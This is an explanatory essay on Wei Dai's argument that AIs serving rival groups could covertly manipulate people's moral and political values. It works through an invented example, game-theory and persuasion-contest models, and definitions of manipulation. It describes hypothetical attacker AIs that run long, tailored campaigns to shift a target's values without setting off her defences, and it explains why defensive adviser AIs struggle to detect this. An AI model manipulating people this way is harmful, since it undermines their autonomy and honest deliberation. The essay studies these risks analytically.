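# Manipulation of people by competing AI systems, and why it is hard to tell from useful information

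## The argument and the terms it uses

Manipulation by competing AI systems is a problem in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing AI from doing serious harm. It arises when many groups each own a capable AI that they can use to move other people's moral and political convictions toward their own. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI and philosophy, described the problem in a short 2018 post, "Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety". Dai argued that manipulating people looks easier than protecting them, because an AI can readily learn to change someone's mind, but nobody knows how to teach an AI to distinguish manipulation from useful information.

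Ana, an invented example, is a schoolteacher whose moral and political views are ordinary and not entirely settled. An animal-protection group wants her to weigh the suffering of farm animals as heavily as human suffering. A religious movement wants her to put duties to family and faith before duties to strangers. A political party devoted to economic growth wants her to judge almost every policy by whether it makes the country richer. Each group owns an AI that can write, hold conversations and track how thousands of individuals respond. Ana hears from all three in articles, messages and online discussions with people who may be passing on words that an AI wrote. She also has a personal AI adviser, which works for her and filters, explains or challenges what the others send.

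One morning the animal-protection group's AI sends her an accurate report on conditions in a poultry shed twenty miles from her school. The report upsets her, she reads more, and over the following months she comes to care far more about animals. She may have learned something important and responded as a thoughtful person should, or the AI may have worked out which true report, on which morning, would start this change, and chosen every later message in the same way. Her AI adviser can read all the messages and confirm that they are true, but it still has to decide whether to warn her.

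A group that uses its AI to change Ana's values is an attacker, and Ana and her adviser together are the defender. Persuasion is any deliberate attempt to change someone's beliefs, values or actions through communication, whether legitimate or not. Manipulation is illegitimate influence, and people disagree about where it begins.

### Values and beliefs

Ana's values are what she wants, or thinks right, for its own sake, as distinct from her beliefs about facts. Whether the hens in that shed are in pain is a question of fact, and how much their pain should count against cheap eggs is a question of value. If Ana stops buying eggs only because she had not known about the shed, the group has changed her beliefs and her shopping but not her values. If she used to think a hen's pain hardly mattered and now thinks it matters as much as a child's, her values have changed. In practice the two are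 hard to separate, because learning facts often leads people to change their values, as it did here.

Dai's argument is mainly about values. Someone could expose a false report about the shed by visiting it. A false moral claim is harder to catch, because philosophers do not agree on which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true moral conclusions. Ana and her adviser could check a bad moral argument line by line and still miss the mistake.

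### Accidental and deliberate corruption

Dai bases both problems on a comparison between people and machine-learning systems. These systems tend to do well on cases like the examples they learned from and badly on unfamiliar ones, a failure researchers call distributional shift. People can also find adversarial examples, inputs built to make a system go wrong, sometimes through changes too small for a person to notice. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of similar weaknesses.

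One of Dai's illustrations is a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. The player has to decide whether it is permissible to shut the game down, whether saving it first helps even if the player never intends to resume it, and whether it matters if an identical copy is running elsewhere. Most people's moral instincts did not form around cases like this and give no steady answer. Leaving the game running is not a safe choice either, because if shutting it down is permissible, leaving it on wastes resources that could have done some good.

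The first problem is that well-meaning AIs could push people into such territory by accident. They could give people new powers, or put them in new situations, faster than their moral thinking can keep up. They could also invent pleasures that some part of human motivation cannot resist, such as stronger versions of today's addictive games and social media. An AI that sincerely tries to find out what someone likes best is in effect searching for inputs that produce a strong response, and some of those inputs will be adversarial examples. Ana might ask her own adviser for the best case against eating meat and get an extremely convincing argument that is wrong. Dai granted that some of this would happen without AI, but expected AI to speed up the dangerous inventions more than the understanding of how to handle them.

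In the second problem, which is the subject here, someone wants Ana's values to be corrupted. The weakness in her values may be the same as in the first problem, but an opponent is deliberately searching for it. A well-meaning AI would stop if it discovered that it was corrupting her, while an attacker's AI would count the discovery as progress. People already corrupt one another's values without AI, and Dai offered cults, conspiracy theories and Nazism as possible examples. The worry is that whatever protects most people against most human persuaders will fail against an AI that is much better at finding weaknesses.

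If Ana judges everything by her values, it is not obvious how those values could be wrong, or how a change in them could count as corruption. Dai had no definition of "corrupt", only an intuition that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value learned in childhood about familiar situations, or one with a deep philosophical justification, seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain.

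What counts as corruption depends on an old dispute in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about. If there are moral truths, or at least truths about what Ana ought to value, then corruption moves her values away from them. If there are none, corruption can only mean that her values change in a way she would object to. Dai thought it a mistake to assume there are no such truths, because that makes the problem look easier and less serious than it may be. It looks easier because an AI need only follow Ana's preferences about how her values develop, and less serious because, if the AI fails, whatever values she ends up with are still hers.

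### The six premises

Dai stated the argument about deliberate corruption in three short paragraphs. It comes apart into six premises.

1. There will be many AIs serving different owners. Dai expected a world of multiple AIs, some of them pursuing goals that no human gave them and others working faithfully for somebody else. This is a multipolar setting: several powerful AI systems serve different owners or goals, and none of them is dominant. The alternative is a world in which one AI, or one owner, has so much power that no rival can interfere. In Ana's case no group can silence the other two or switch off her adviser.

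2. Each owner gains by shifting other people's values in its own direction. If the religious movement wins Ana over, it gains a vote, some donations and a person who will put its case to her friends. Dai added that the incentive remains even where other people lose more than the owner gains.

3. The attacker has an objective that it can measure. A machine-learning system improves by trying something, receiving a score and adjusting, so it learns fastest where the score is easy to obtain. Here it is easy. The growth party's AI can check whether Ana now says she accepts the party's values, or whether she has begun to act in ways that benefit the party. The attack that Dai had in mind is undramatic. An owner tells an AI to talk with someone in the owner's name, for years if necessary, so as to maximise the chance that this person adopts a doctrine and starts to spread it, and to do so without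 setting off the person's defences. To the target it would look like a normal conversation about what is right.

4. The defender has no such objective, because manipulation and useful discussion are hard to tell apart. To train Ana's adviser in the same way, someone would have to mark each of its warnings as correct or as a false alarm, and nobody has the answer key. An adviser that earned its score by keeping Ana's values fixed would block good arguments along with bad ones. If it earned its score by stopping falsehoods, it would let through the report on the poultry shed and everything that followed. Ana's own verdict does not settle the matter, since a person whom someone has manipulated successfully may be quite content with her new views. In a later exchange with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, under Christiano's post *Decoupling Deliberation from Competition*, Dai wrote that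 a sane civilisation would already have many people studying which behaviours count as manipulation and how to enforce agreements against them. Dai put the number then doing so at approximately zero.

5. Cutting off contact would protect people but stunt their moral development. Ana could refuse all messages from outside. To be safe she would have to refuse her friends' messages too, because she cannot know whether a friend is by now a mouthpiece for some group's AI. But people work out what they value partly by talking to others who have had different experiences and who take different views seriously. Behind a complete barrier she would keep the values she has today, including any that she would have come to regard as mistakes.

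6. Agents with simple values have a further advantage. Dai had in mind AIs with a simple goal of their own, and AIs aligned to users who think that their own values are simple. Such agents seemed to Dai better placed both to change other people's values and to guard their own. If the growth party's leaders are certain that wealth is all that matters, they can tell their AI to block any message that might change their minds. Ana thinks she may still have something to learn, so she cannot give that order.

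Premises 1 and 2 supply the motive for manipulation, and premises 3 and 4 together imply that attackers have an advantage over defenders. Premise 5 rules out the only defence that doesn't require recognising manipulation. Attackers would still have the advantage without premise 6, but nobody could predict whose values would spread. If all six premises hold, people's values will depend heavily on who had the most effective persuader, and may differ from those they would have reached by thinking and talking freely.

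### Why alignment to users does not remove the problem

Much work on AI safety aims at alignment. Whether success there would also deal with Ana's situation depends on what "alignment" means. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, defined it narrowly, calling an AI aligned with an operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns the AI's motives toward one person or group and leaves open whether what the operator wants is good for anybody else.

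Suppose researchers solve this problem completely, and every AI in Ana's case is aligned in Christiano's sense. The religious movement tells its AI to get Ana to adopt the movement's values. The AI tries to do what the movement, its operator, wants. Ana is a third party, so this alignment doesn't protect her. It may even leave her worse off, because the movement can trust an aligned AI with a long, delicate campaign that it would not risk giving to an unreliable one.

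The defence does not work even if the adviser is aligned. Christiano said explicitly that alignment concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. An assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it was trying to get what the person wanted. Ana's adviser can likewise be perfectly aligned with her, try as hard as it can to protect her values, and still fail because it cannot tell a manipulative message from a helpful one. Premise 4 is a claim about why the ability to tell them apart is hard to train.

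Other researchers have used "alignment" more broadly, for AI that reliably pursues beneficial goals or for the whole task of making advanced AI turn out well. Under the broadest definition, Ana's problem is an alignment problem. Dai preferred broad usage partly for that reason, and objected that the narrow definition excluded the defence of human values from "alignment" and made it sound less urgent. Christiano replied that the two problems are different enough to deserve separate names and separate study. Dai thought the risk that well-motivated AIs corrupt human values was comparable to the risk from badly motivated ones, while Christiano guessed that effort spent on how society's values change would do perhaps a tenth as much good as effort spent on alignment. Christiano also held that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as composing one, which puts premise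 4 in doubt. They agreed that alignment in the narrow sense would not solve the problem. In *Decoupling Deliberation from Competition*, Christiano wrote that it does not address manipulation between people who are trying to work out what they want, and he was not sure that any clean answer exists. From here on, an "aligned AI" is one aligned in the narrow sense, meaning that it tries to do what its own user or owner wants, which may be bad for everyone else.

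The AI systems that companies sell to the public are not purely obedient, and some of their developers' rules are directly relevant to people in Ana's position. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how Anthropic intends its model Claude to behave, compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients ask for but will not break the safety codes that protect other people. OpenAI's equivalent, the *Model Spec* (2025), commits the company to not allowing its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Such rules go beyond alignment to the user, because they are limits that a developer places on what a user can get.

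But somebody has to recognise manipulation before these limits can be applied. Askell and Carlsmith's honesty rules are strict and bar Claude from manipulating anyone, but they cover only Claude's own sincere assertions. Claude isn't lying when it writes a persuasive essay at a user's request, because both know that the essay need not express Claude's view. Separate rules on avoiding harm cover whether Claude should help a user manipulate somebody else, and they call for weighing harms against benefits case by case. So if the animal-protection group asked Claude for a year of true and moving messages addressed to Ana, Claude would have to judge whether the request was advocacy or manipulation. Ana's adviser has to make the same judgement with less information, since it sees the messages but not the instructions behind them. A developer's rules also bind only its own models, so a group that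 trains its own AI can leave them out.

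## Why groups would use AI to change each other's values

Even a group that isn't bound by a developer's rules needs a reason to use its AI to manipulate people like Ana. According to Dai's second premise, the reason is that an owner gains by shifting other people's values toward its own. Whether that is true depends on how much a campaign costs, what it achieves and how rivals respond. Even if it is true, some values may be better suited to winning this competition than others.

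### Two groups that both lose

The numbers here are invented for illustration. The religious movement and the growth party each start with 50 points of influence, a rough measure that covers votes, money and people willing to speak up for them. A group that manipulates the other's supporters takes 10 points from the other group but loses 2 points running the campaign. The target loses another 2 points because its remaining members quarrel or stop trusting one another.

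| | Party holds back | Party manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **Movement holds back** | Movement 50, party 50 | Movement 38, party 58 |
| **Movement manipulates** | Movement 58, party 38 | Movement 46, party 46 |

If the party holds back, the movement gets 50 by holding back too and 58 by manipulating. If the party manipulates, the movement gets 38 by holding back and 46 by manipulating. Either way, the movement gains 8 points by manipulating, and the party faces the same choice. So both manipulate and both finish with 46, although each would have had 50 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

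The 8 points are the 10 that the manipulator captures minus the 2 that it uses. Manipulation therefore benefits the manipulator whenever a campaign captures more influence than it uses, however much it harms the target. This is why Dai could say that the incentive remains even when other people lose more than the owner gains, as happens here when a lone manipulator gains 8 points and its target loses 12.

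The groups might behave better if the numbers were different, since no group would run a campaign that used up more than 10 points. Groups that deal with each other for years might also refrain from manipulation if each could detect the other's cheating and retaliate. AI is likely to weaken both restraints, because campaigns take fewer resources with AI, and a campaign that looks like ordinary conversation gives the other side nothing definite to retaliate against. An agreement not to manipulate faces the same difficulty.

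Christiano's post on deliberation and competition described another problem, which isn't in the table. If two people can manipulate each other, each has a motive to become smarter faster than the other. Someone who would rather take things slowly may then hand decisions to an AI they don't yet trust.

### What a campaign can win

The example simply assumes that a campaign captures 10 points. Economists have a model of how effort turns into persuasion. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, treated advertising, lobbying, lawsuits and election campaigns as contests in which rivals spend resources on producing evidence and an audience then chooses between them. If side A spends *a* and side B spends *b*, the basic formula is:

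chance that A wins = f(*a*) / (f(*a*) + f(*b*))

Here *f* is a function that rises with spending. In the simplest case *f*(*a*) is *a*, so a side that spends twice as much as its rival wins two times out of three. Equal spending gives each side an even chance, whether both spend a little or a lot.

That makes the contest wasteful. Suppose the prize is 20 points of influence and the groups spend the same kind of points on their campaigns. A's expected result is 20*a*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*, and B's is the same with the letters exchanged. When both spend 5, neither can improve its result by changing only its own spending. Each then has an even chance of winning, as it would if neither had spent anything, but together they have spent 10 points, half the value of the prize.

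The two economists derived the formula from an account of how the audience reasons. The audience starts with some odds that A is right, looks at the evidence from both sides, and revises the odds by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability. The strength of a side's evidence depends on what it spends and on whether it has the truth on its side. In terms of odds, a simple version of the result is:

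odds that A is right after hearing both sides = starting odds × truth factor × f(*a*)/f(*b*)

The truth factor is greater than 1 if A is right, because good evidence is easier to find for a true claim, and less than 1 if A is wrong. Suppose the animal-protection group correctly tells Ana that the hens in the shed are in pain, and the growth party denies it. Ana starts undecided and the truth factor is 1.5. If both sides spend the same amount, the group has a 60 per cent chance of convincing her. If the party spends three times as much as the group, the chance falls to one in three. With a truth factor of 9, the group would still have a 75 per cent chance when outspent three to one.

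The meaning of the truth factor is less clear when the dispute is about values. In *Contested Persuasion*, Skaperdas and Vaidya also use it to represent how close a proposal is to what the audience already wants, and they suggested applying the model to ideological struggles, such as the one between Enlightenment thinkers and their conservative opponents. On this reading, Ana's present values give her some protection, because a group that wants something far from them has to spend more. But enough spending can overcome any fixed factor, and the protection also changes as her values do. A proposal that was far from her values last year may be close to them after twelve months of well-chosen messages.

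In this model, AI changes a group's chances only if it changes the ratio of f(*a*) to f(*b*). If AI makes everybody's messages ten times as effective, both grow tenfold and the chances stay the same. A group gains by having better AI than the other side, or more of it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, described an experiment in which people gave more of a small cash bonus to charity after talking with an AI than after talking with hired canvassers. The researchers thought that persuasion of this quality could concentrate influence among those who are already powerful or, if it became cheap and widely available, help small charities, grassroots activists and people who represent themselves in court.

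The outcome also depends on how well the rivals know the audience. While they are unsure where the audience starts, a rival can improve its chance of winning by spending more. But if they know exactly where it starts, and the audience picks the side that seems likelier to be right, the side whose evidence passes a certain threshold is sure to win. An AI that had followed Ana for years would know her starting point very well, so the contest over her would move towards this second case, where a small advantage decides the outcome.

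Another version of the model applies when each side either finds convincing evidence or finds none, and spending more raises its chance of finding some. The result then depends on the difference between the two sides' chances rather than their ratio. Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya (2016), in *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests*, found that with one function of this type, each side's best level of spending is the same whatever its rival spends. A group that cut back its campaign would not lead its rival to cut back too, so both sides face the same trap as in the two-group example.

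All these versions assume an audience that takes evidence at face value and never asks who produced it or why. Skaperdas and Vaidya thought this assumption was nearly true of judges and juries and a fair approximation elsewhere, since psychologists find that people seldom think through all the motives behind the messages they receive. Many economists instead assume a sophisticated audience that discounts political advertising until it has no effect. Ana fits neither description. She knows persuaders are at work but not which messages are theirs, so she can't discount the right ones.

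### Whether every group can copy the winner

So far the groups have differed only in how much they spend and how close they are to the truth or to Ana's views. If they are otherwise equally good at changing people's values, competition wastes influence but doesn't favor anybody's values. Christiano proposed a general form of this idea in 2019 and called it the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, whatever an AI with goals of its own might do to gain influence over the long-run future, a human group of similar size can do something analogous and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, meaning its holder can use it later for whatever they turn out to want.

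The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could put a mark anywhere, then pretend to be going second and follow that strategy, since an extra mark never does any harm. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. Christiano makes a much looser claim about the world, that the struggle for influence is roughly symmetric in the same way, so a group can copy whatever works for its rivals.

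The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained the idea in a July 2025 talk on whether good values can compete. A utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, is competing with an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. The utilitarian can do everything the AI does until the end, when the utilitarian makes happiness and the AI makes paperclips. In Ana's case, if the growth party finds that years of friendly conversation win people over, the animal-protection group can use the same method. Each group would then keep roughly the share of influence it began with.

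Christiano offered the assumption as an approximation and listed many ways it could fail. Several depend on what the values are. For example, some values may be easier to argue for than others. If people remain an important part of what the AIs are trying to influence, groups with easily argued values will gain and the others will lose, even if everyone has equally good AI.

Some values may also be easier to give to an AI because success is easier to measure. The growth party can judge success by figures that governments publish every quarter, but nobody knows how to measure whether Ana's pupils are becoming thoughtful and kind, as she wants. Strategy-stealing works only if an AI is equally good at pursuing any goal its owner might choose. If it is better at pursuing measurable goals, those goals will gain influence even if few people think they matter most. The same may be true of institutions,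 since people can more easily build an organisation around a target when they can check whether it has been met.

Dai worried that some of the most effective strategies may be too complex for the people who need to copy them. If so, an AI that respects its user's mistaken preferences will do worse than a rival that has no user to respect. Christiano answered that the user need not approve every move, and that a sensible user would ask for something broad, such as gaining resources while keeping the user in control of them. That may work for making money, but it is less reassuring for persuasion, where a rival is trying to change the user's own idea of what they want.

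### The advantage of simple values

Dai's sixth premise is that agents with simple values would be better both at changing other people's values and at protecting their own, which is one way strategy-stealing could fail.

One reason is that the leaders of the growth party can give their AI a complete goal now. Ana would have to list her pupils, her friends, honesty, fairness and perhaps the hens, and then explain how much of each to give up for the others. She knows she would get some of it wrong. Her AI therefore has to keep asking her for guidance, and anyone who can influence her in the meantime can influence what it does next.

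The leaders can also choose value lock-in, which means fixing their present values, or their AI's, so that no later argument can change them. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, would make it technically possible for people to preserve a precise statement of their values and set up institutions that would very probably go on pursuing them for millions of years. The claim covers a wide variety of values, including nuanced ones, so the technology does not itself favour simple values over complicated ones. However, people who are certain of their values are more likely to want lock-in because they think they lose nothing by ruling out later changes, while Ana, who is not certain, has a good reason to keep hers open to revision.

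Staying unsure about moral questions gives an attacker more to work with. Dai illustrated this with threats. Suppose someone threatens to create a vast number of suffering simulated people unless Ana hands over some money. If she were sure that enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering, she could refuse and spend the money on creating happy people instead. If she suspects that preventing suffering matters more than anything else, she has a reason to pay. Dai described this as a larger "attack surface". Each moral view she takes seriously, without being sure of it, gives an attacker another way to influence her with a threat or an argument.

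Carlsmith listed other ways that good values might be a disadvantage. People with moral scruples may refuse to lie when their rivals are willing to. Agents who reflect less may move faster, even if they make mistakes they would regret on reflection. Other agents may not care whether their values drift, and so save the effort of preventing it. An agent can therefore gain an advantage either by locking in its values or by not caring whether they change. People who want their values to change, but only for good reasons, must put a lot of effort into telling good changes from bad ones.

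However, the simplest values need not win. Carlsmith acknowledged when answering questions that it is easy to make strategy-stealing fail if one can choose the rival from all possible value systems, and a real rival may have scruples and vulnerabilities of its own. Which competitor is stronger can also depend on the setting, as a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. Values that are easy to guard may still be hard to persuade people to adopt. Judging everything by wealth is far from what Ana wants, so in the economists' model a party would have to spend heavily to persuade her to do it. The great religions, whose teachings are not simple, have won many more converts than any philosophy with a single principle.

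An AI with a simple goal can get around this because it doesn't have to persuade Ana of that goal. It can argue for whatever would lead her to act in ways that serve the goal. For example, it can praise the dignity of hard work to someone who would never accept that only wealth matters. But an AI with complicated goals could do that too, so Dai's premise is more convincing about guarding values than about spreading them.

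Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who discussed these problems with Dai in 2021, expected that few people would choose to lock in their values. Dai had argued that many people compete for status within their group by showing loyalty to its cause, and would ask their AIs to help. Shah agreed that they would ask for help, but pointed out that the views that earn status change over time, so someone who had permanently fixed their opinions would be at a disadvantage later.

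Dai replied that most people do not plan that far ahead. A few members of a group would use AI to strengthen their convictions, the others would admire them for it, and more would copy them to keep up. Dai compared this to past purity spirals, in which members of a movement tried to outdo one another in strictness. It could happen in small steps. For example, an AI might filter out hostile articles one year and doubtful friends the next. This kind of lock-in is more plausible than a single irrevocable choice because nobody has to intend the result. Dai also expected the least cautious people to move first and perhaps force everyone else to follow. Shah found that only plausible, because competition has not yet made people sacrifice everything else they care about.

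### Bargaining instead of fighting

Both groups in the example prefer 50 points each to 46, so both would gain from a truce. Their AIs might be better at arranging one than people are. Dai suggested that AIs might even merge, securely and verifiably, into a single system that pursues a mixture of their goals. Carlsmith was hopeful that better technology would help rivals avoid many of the contests that leave everyone worse off.

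Dai cautioned that the terms of a merger would probably reflect the balance of power before it. If only the movement in the example could manipulate, it would get 58 without a deal and the party would get 38. A deal saves the 4 points that the campaign would have destroyed, and if the two sides share the saving equally, they settle on 60 and 40. The party loses a fifth of its influence because the movement could have used manipulation, even though neither side does. If simple values give a group an advantage in manipulation, they will also give it an advantage in negotiating a merger.

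An early deal might be fairer. Christiano observed that two people who don't yet know which of them will end up stronger have good reason to promise each other respect. But if they talk at a comfortable pace while their AIs compete at full speed, they will find out who is winning before they agree on anything, and the stronger one will then have less reason to promise. If they rush, they may commit to an agreement before they have worked out what they want.

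People would also have to live with whatever the AIs agreed. Dai was pessimistic about coordination that involves humans, citing governments that undo their predecessors' policies and lawmakers whose pet projects together leave almost everyone worse off. Shah thought democratic politics was a misleading guide because politicians have to aim at re-election as well as at what voters want. Shah expected coordination to be much easier with aligned AIs acting for everybody.

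A truce is impossible, though, if one side does not prefer peace to mutual manipulation. Suppose the movement cares only about its lead over the party. That lead is zero whether both sides hold back or both manipulate, so the movement gains nothing from a truce, while manipulating an unprepared rival would put it 20 points ahead. People value some things in this way. *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Dai's later list, includes both zero-sum values, such as the desire for status, and AI manipulation of humans.

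Carlsmith's extreme case was a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. The paperclip maker would agree not to waste resources in a race, since it wants them for paperclips, but the locust would refuse because it wants to burn through them. A group that valued only the spread of its ideology would similarly see the long campaign to convert Ana as good in itself, and would have no reason to call it off.

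Where bargaining fails, someone would have to restrain such agents by force or by law. Carlsmith concluded that the best futures probably require a good deal of this restraint, and that it is frightening. Whoever is strong enough to stop certain values from spreading may be tyrannical or incompetent, or may halt moral change.

### How likely the worst outcome is

Shah accepted much of Dai's reasoning but thought a catastrophe from AI persuasion unlikely, and put the risk at about 1 in 1,000. That figure covers only existential catastrophes, which permanently ruin humanity's future, and only those that solving the persuasion problem alone would have prevented. Shah called the numbers behind the estimate very fake and offered them only because Dai had asked for some.

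The figure was low partly because several things have to go wrong together. People have to use AI to become extremely persuasive rather than retire in comfort to small communities of their own. AI has to be better at persuading people than at protecting them from persuasion, or people have to decline the protection. And the result has to be bad enough to ruin the future. Shah did not assign these separate probabilities, but if each had a 1 in 10 chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 1 in 1,000.

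Shah had two other reasons. First, a little thought would produce somewhere between 10 and 300 other risks that sounded about as plausible, and since each could be decisive in only some possible futures, none could be very large. Second, a society that let persuasion get so far out of hand would probably be bad at cooperating in general, so something else might well destroy it even if someone solved this problem.

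Shah estimated that alignment failure was about 100 times as likely as a catastrophe from persuasion. Shah attributed most of the difference to the number of similar risks and the likelihood of some other disaster, neither of which lowers the estimate for alignment. Dai considered a ratio of 100 extreme and put it between 1 and 5. They were using a 10 per cent risk of alignment failure, so Dai's ratio would put the risk from persuasion between 2 and 10 per cent.

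The two-group example weakens the first of Shah's three conditions. If a group gains by manipulating others whatever they do, the comfortable communities cannot stay out of the contest just by not wanting to persuade anyone, because their neighbours still gain by persuading them. A few ambitious groups are enough to start it. The example doesn't show whether AI will be better at manipulating people than at protecting them, or whether the result would be bad enough to ruin the future, so it doesn't affect Shah's other two reasons, which account for most of the hundredfold ratio.

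## Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Whether AI will be better at manipulating people than at protecting them depends partly on what manipulation is. This report has so far defined it as illegitimate influence, but Ana's adviser cannot tell from that definition which messages deserve a warning. Philosophers have proposed definitions since the 1970s, and AI researchers have recently added their own. Even ordinary messages that Ana might receive count as manipulation under some of these definitions but not others.

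Here are five such messages. None of them contains a false statement of fact.

1. A one-sided list. The animal-protection group's AI sends Ana ten true facts about the poultry shed and leaves out the improvements that the farmer made last year. She doesn't know that anything is missing, and ends up with a worse opinion of the farm than the full record supports.

2. An accurate appeal to fear. The religious movement's AI tells her about an old man who died alone and lay undiscovered for three weeks, and adds the true figures for how often this happens. The AI wants to frighten her and succeeds, but she is no more afraid than the figures warrant.

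3. A sincere argument for a false moral conclusion. The growth party's AI sets out the argument that convinced the party's own leaders that a policy is good only if it makes the country richer. Suppose that this conclusion is false, and that neither the leaders nor Ana can find the mistake.

4. A tailored argument. The animal-protection group's AI has fifty sound arguments for giving more weight to animals' suffering. It predicts that one comparing hens with dogs will move Ana most, because she grew up with a dog, and it sends her only that one.

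5. A declared advocate. The religious movement's AI tells her at the start whom it works for, that it wants her to put family and faith first, and that she will hear only its side. It then makes the best honest case it can.

At first glance, the one-sided list is manipulative, while the sincere argument and the declared advocate are honest. The frightening story and the tailored argument could be either.

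### Definitions from philosophy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) covers the main philosophical accounts and their difficulties. One account is that manipulation bypasses reason, changing what people do without any input from their rational deliberation. Subliminal advertising would be an example if it worked as well as people imagine. None of the five messages bypasses Ana's reason, because she reads each one and thinks about it. But guilt trips and exaggeration don't bypass reason either, so the account leaves out most of what people call manipulation.

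A looser definition counts any non-rational influence on someone's thinking as manipulation. The story about the old man would then be manipulation, since it works partly through fear. So would showing people graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body, or asking a bully to imagine being the victim. A defender of this definition could reply that feelings are part of good reasoning when they suit the situation. That is plausible, but we would then need a way to tell which appeals to feeling are suitable, which a definition of manipulation is supposed to provide.

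Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation in 2019 as hidden influence, which means influencing people "in a way they aren't consciously aware of" and couldn't easily become aware of. Under this definition, the one-sided list counts as manipulation because Ana doesn't know that anything is missing, but the frightening story doesn't count, since its purpose is obvious.

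The argument about dogs is harder to place. Ana can see the whole argument, but she can't see that an AI chose it from fifty because of her childhood. If the reason for sending a message must also be visible, the argument is manipulation, but so is almost everything an AI writes. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that people understand very little about how AI systems work, which means that much of what these systems do may already be covert. By that standard, even a truthful answer from Ana's own adviser could be manipulation.

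The hidden-influence account also misses open manipulation, such as a child nagging for a phone or a relative using guilt to get their way. For this reason, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness only as a useful proxy for manipulation, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats it as a common feature that is neither necessary nor sufficient. Carroll and colleagues defended a closer link between covertness and manipulation. They argued that influence people notice is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't, so only unnoticed influence is manipulation. But they define coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable option, so nagging doesn't qualify, because the parent can still say no.

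Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if too much of it goes to something less important. Iago is a classic manipulator because he fills Othello with unfounded jealousy. By this account, the one-sided list is manipulative because it gives Ana a false opinion of the farm and draws her attention away from the improvements. The frightening story is not manipulative, because her fear is in proportion, and neither is the argument about dogs, because it is sound.

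Whether the argument about wealth is manipulative depends on whose standards count. Noggle's 1996 definition uses the speaker's own. The party's leaders believe their argument, so by this definition they are not manipulating anyone. But the definition also implies, implausibly, that a preacher who sincerely thinks sinners ought to live in terror could terrify Ana without manipulating her. Other philosophers use whatever standards are correct. The preacher is then a manipulator, but so are the party's leaders and anyone else who sincerely argues for a mistaken moral view. Both definitions also have trouble accounting for charm, nagging and emotional blackmail, which can work without putting anything faulty into the target's mind.

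Nagging and emotional blackmail fit better with the idea that manipulation is pressure short of coercion. In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course and could refuse it, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. None of Ana's five messages puts this kind of pressure on her, because no group threatens to do anything if she disagrees. But most philosophers who write about pressure think that only some manipulation involves it, so a message without pressure can still be manipulative.

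### Definitions written for AI

An AI may manipulate people even if nobody intended it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications on a platform and keeps whatever gets more people to do something, such as vote for a certain candidate. The algorithm could end up using tricks that anyone would call manipulation if a person had chosen them.

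Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems in terms of four features. An AI has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. It has intent if its behaviour makes sense as planning toward some objective. Its influence is covert to the extent that people don't know how it is trying to change them. The influence is harmful if people would have been better off without it.

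They found problems with using any of these features in a definition. A system could manipulate someone by chance, with no incentive to do so. Researchers have no agreed way to measure an AI's intent, and people disagree about which changes are harmful. If manipulation requires all four features, then the frightening story, the argument about wealth and the declared advocate are not manipulation, because they are not covert. The one-sided list and the argument about dogs are manipulation only if they harm Ana. Some researchers have avoided the question of harm by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. By that definition, as Carroll and colleagues observed, software that orders a pupil's maths exercises to help the pupil learn is manipulative, and presumably Ana is too when she plans a lesson.

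The philosopher Michael Klenk argued in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that Noggle's approach, though the most influential, fails where it matters most. In Klenk's own account, manipulators influence people without caring whether their method shows those people a good reason to change. This describes Dai's attacker well, because an AI that learns only from whether Ana changes her mind has no incentive to care whether her reasons are good. The account also gives a new answer about the argument comparing hens with dogs. The AI manipulated Ana if it would have sent a bad argument had a bad one worked better, even though the argument it did send is sound. If it would only ever send sound arguments, it probably didn't manipulate her, but Ana's adviser can't tell which is the case by reading the argument.

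*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) separates harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. It defines rational persuasion as giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves. The process is therefore harmful even when the outcome is good. Rational persuasion involves no such harm in the process, but it can still have a harmful outcome. For example, someone might use good arguments to persuade a parent to serve a nutritious meal when neither knows that the child is allergic to it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) keeps this distinction for Google DeepMind's later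 experiments.

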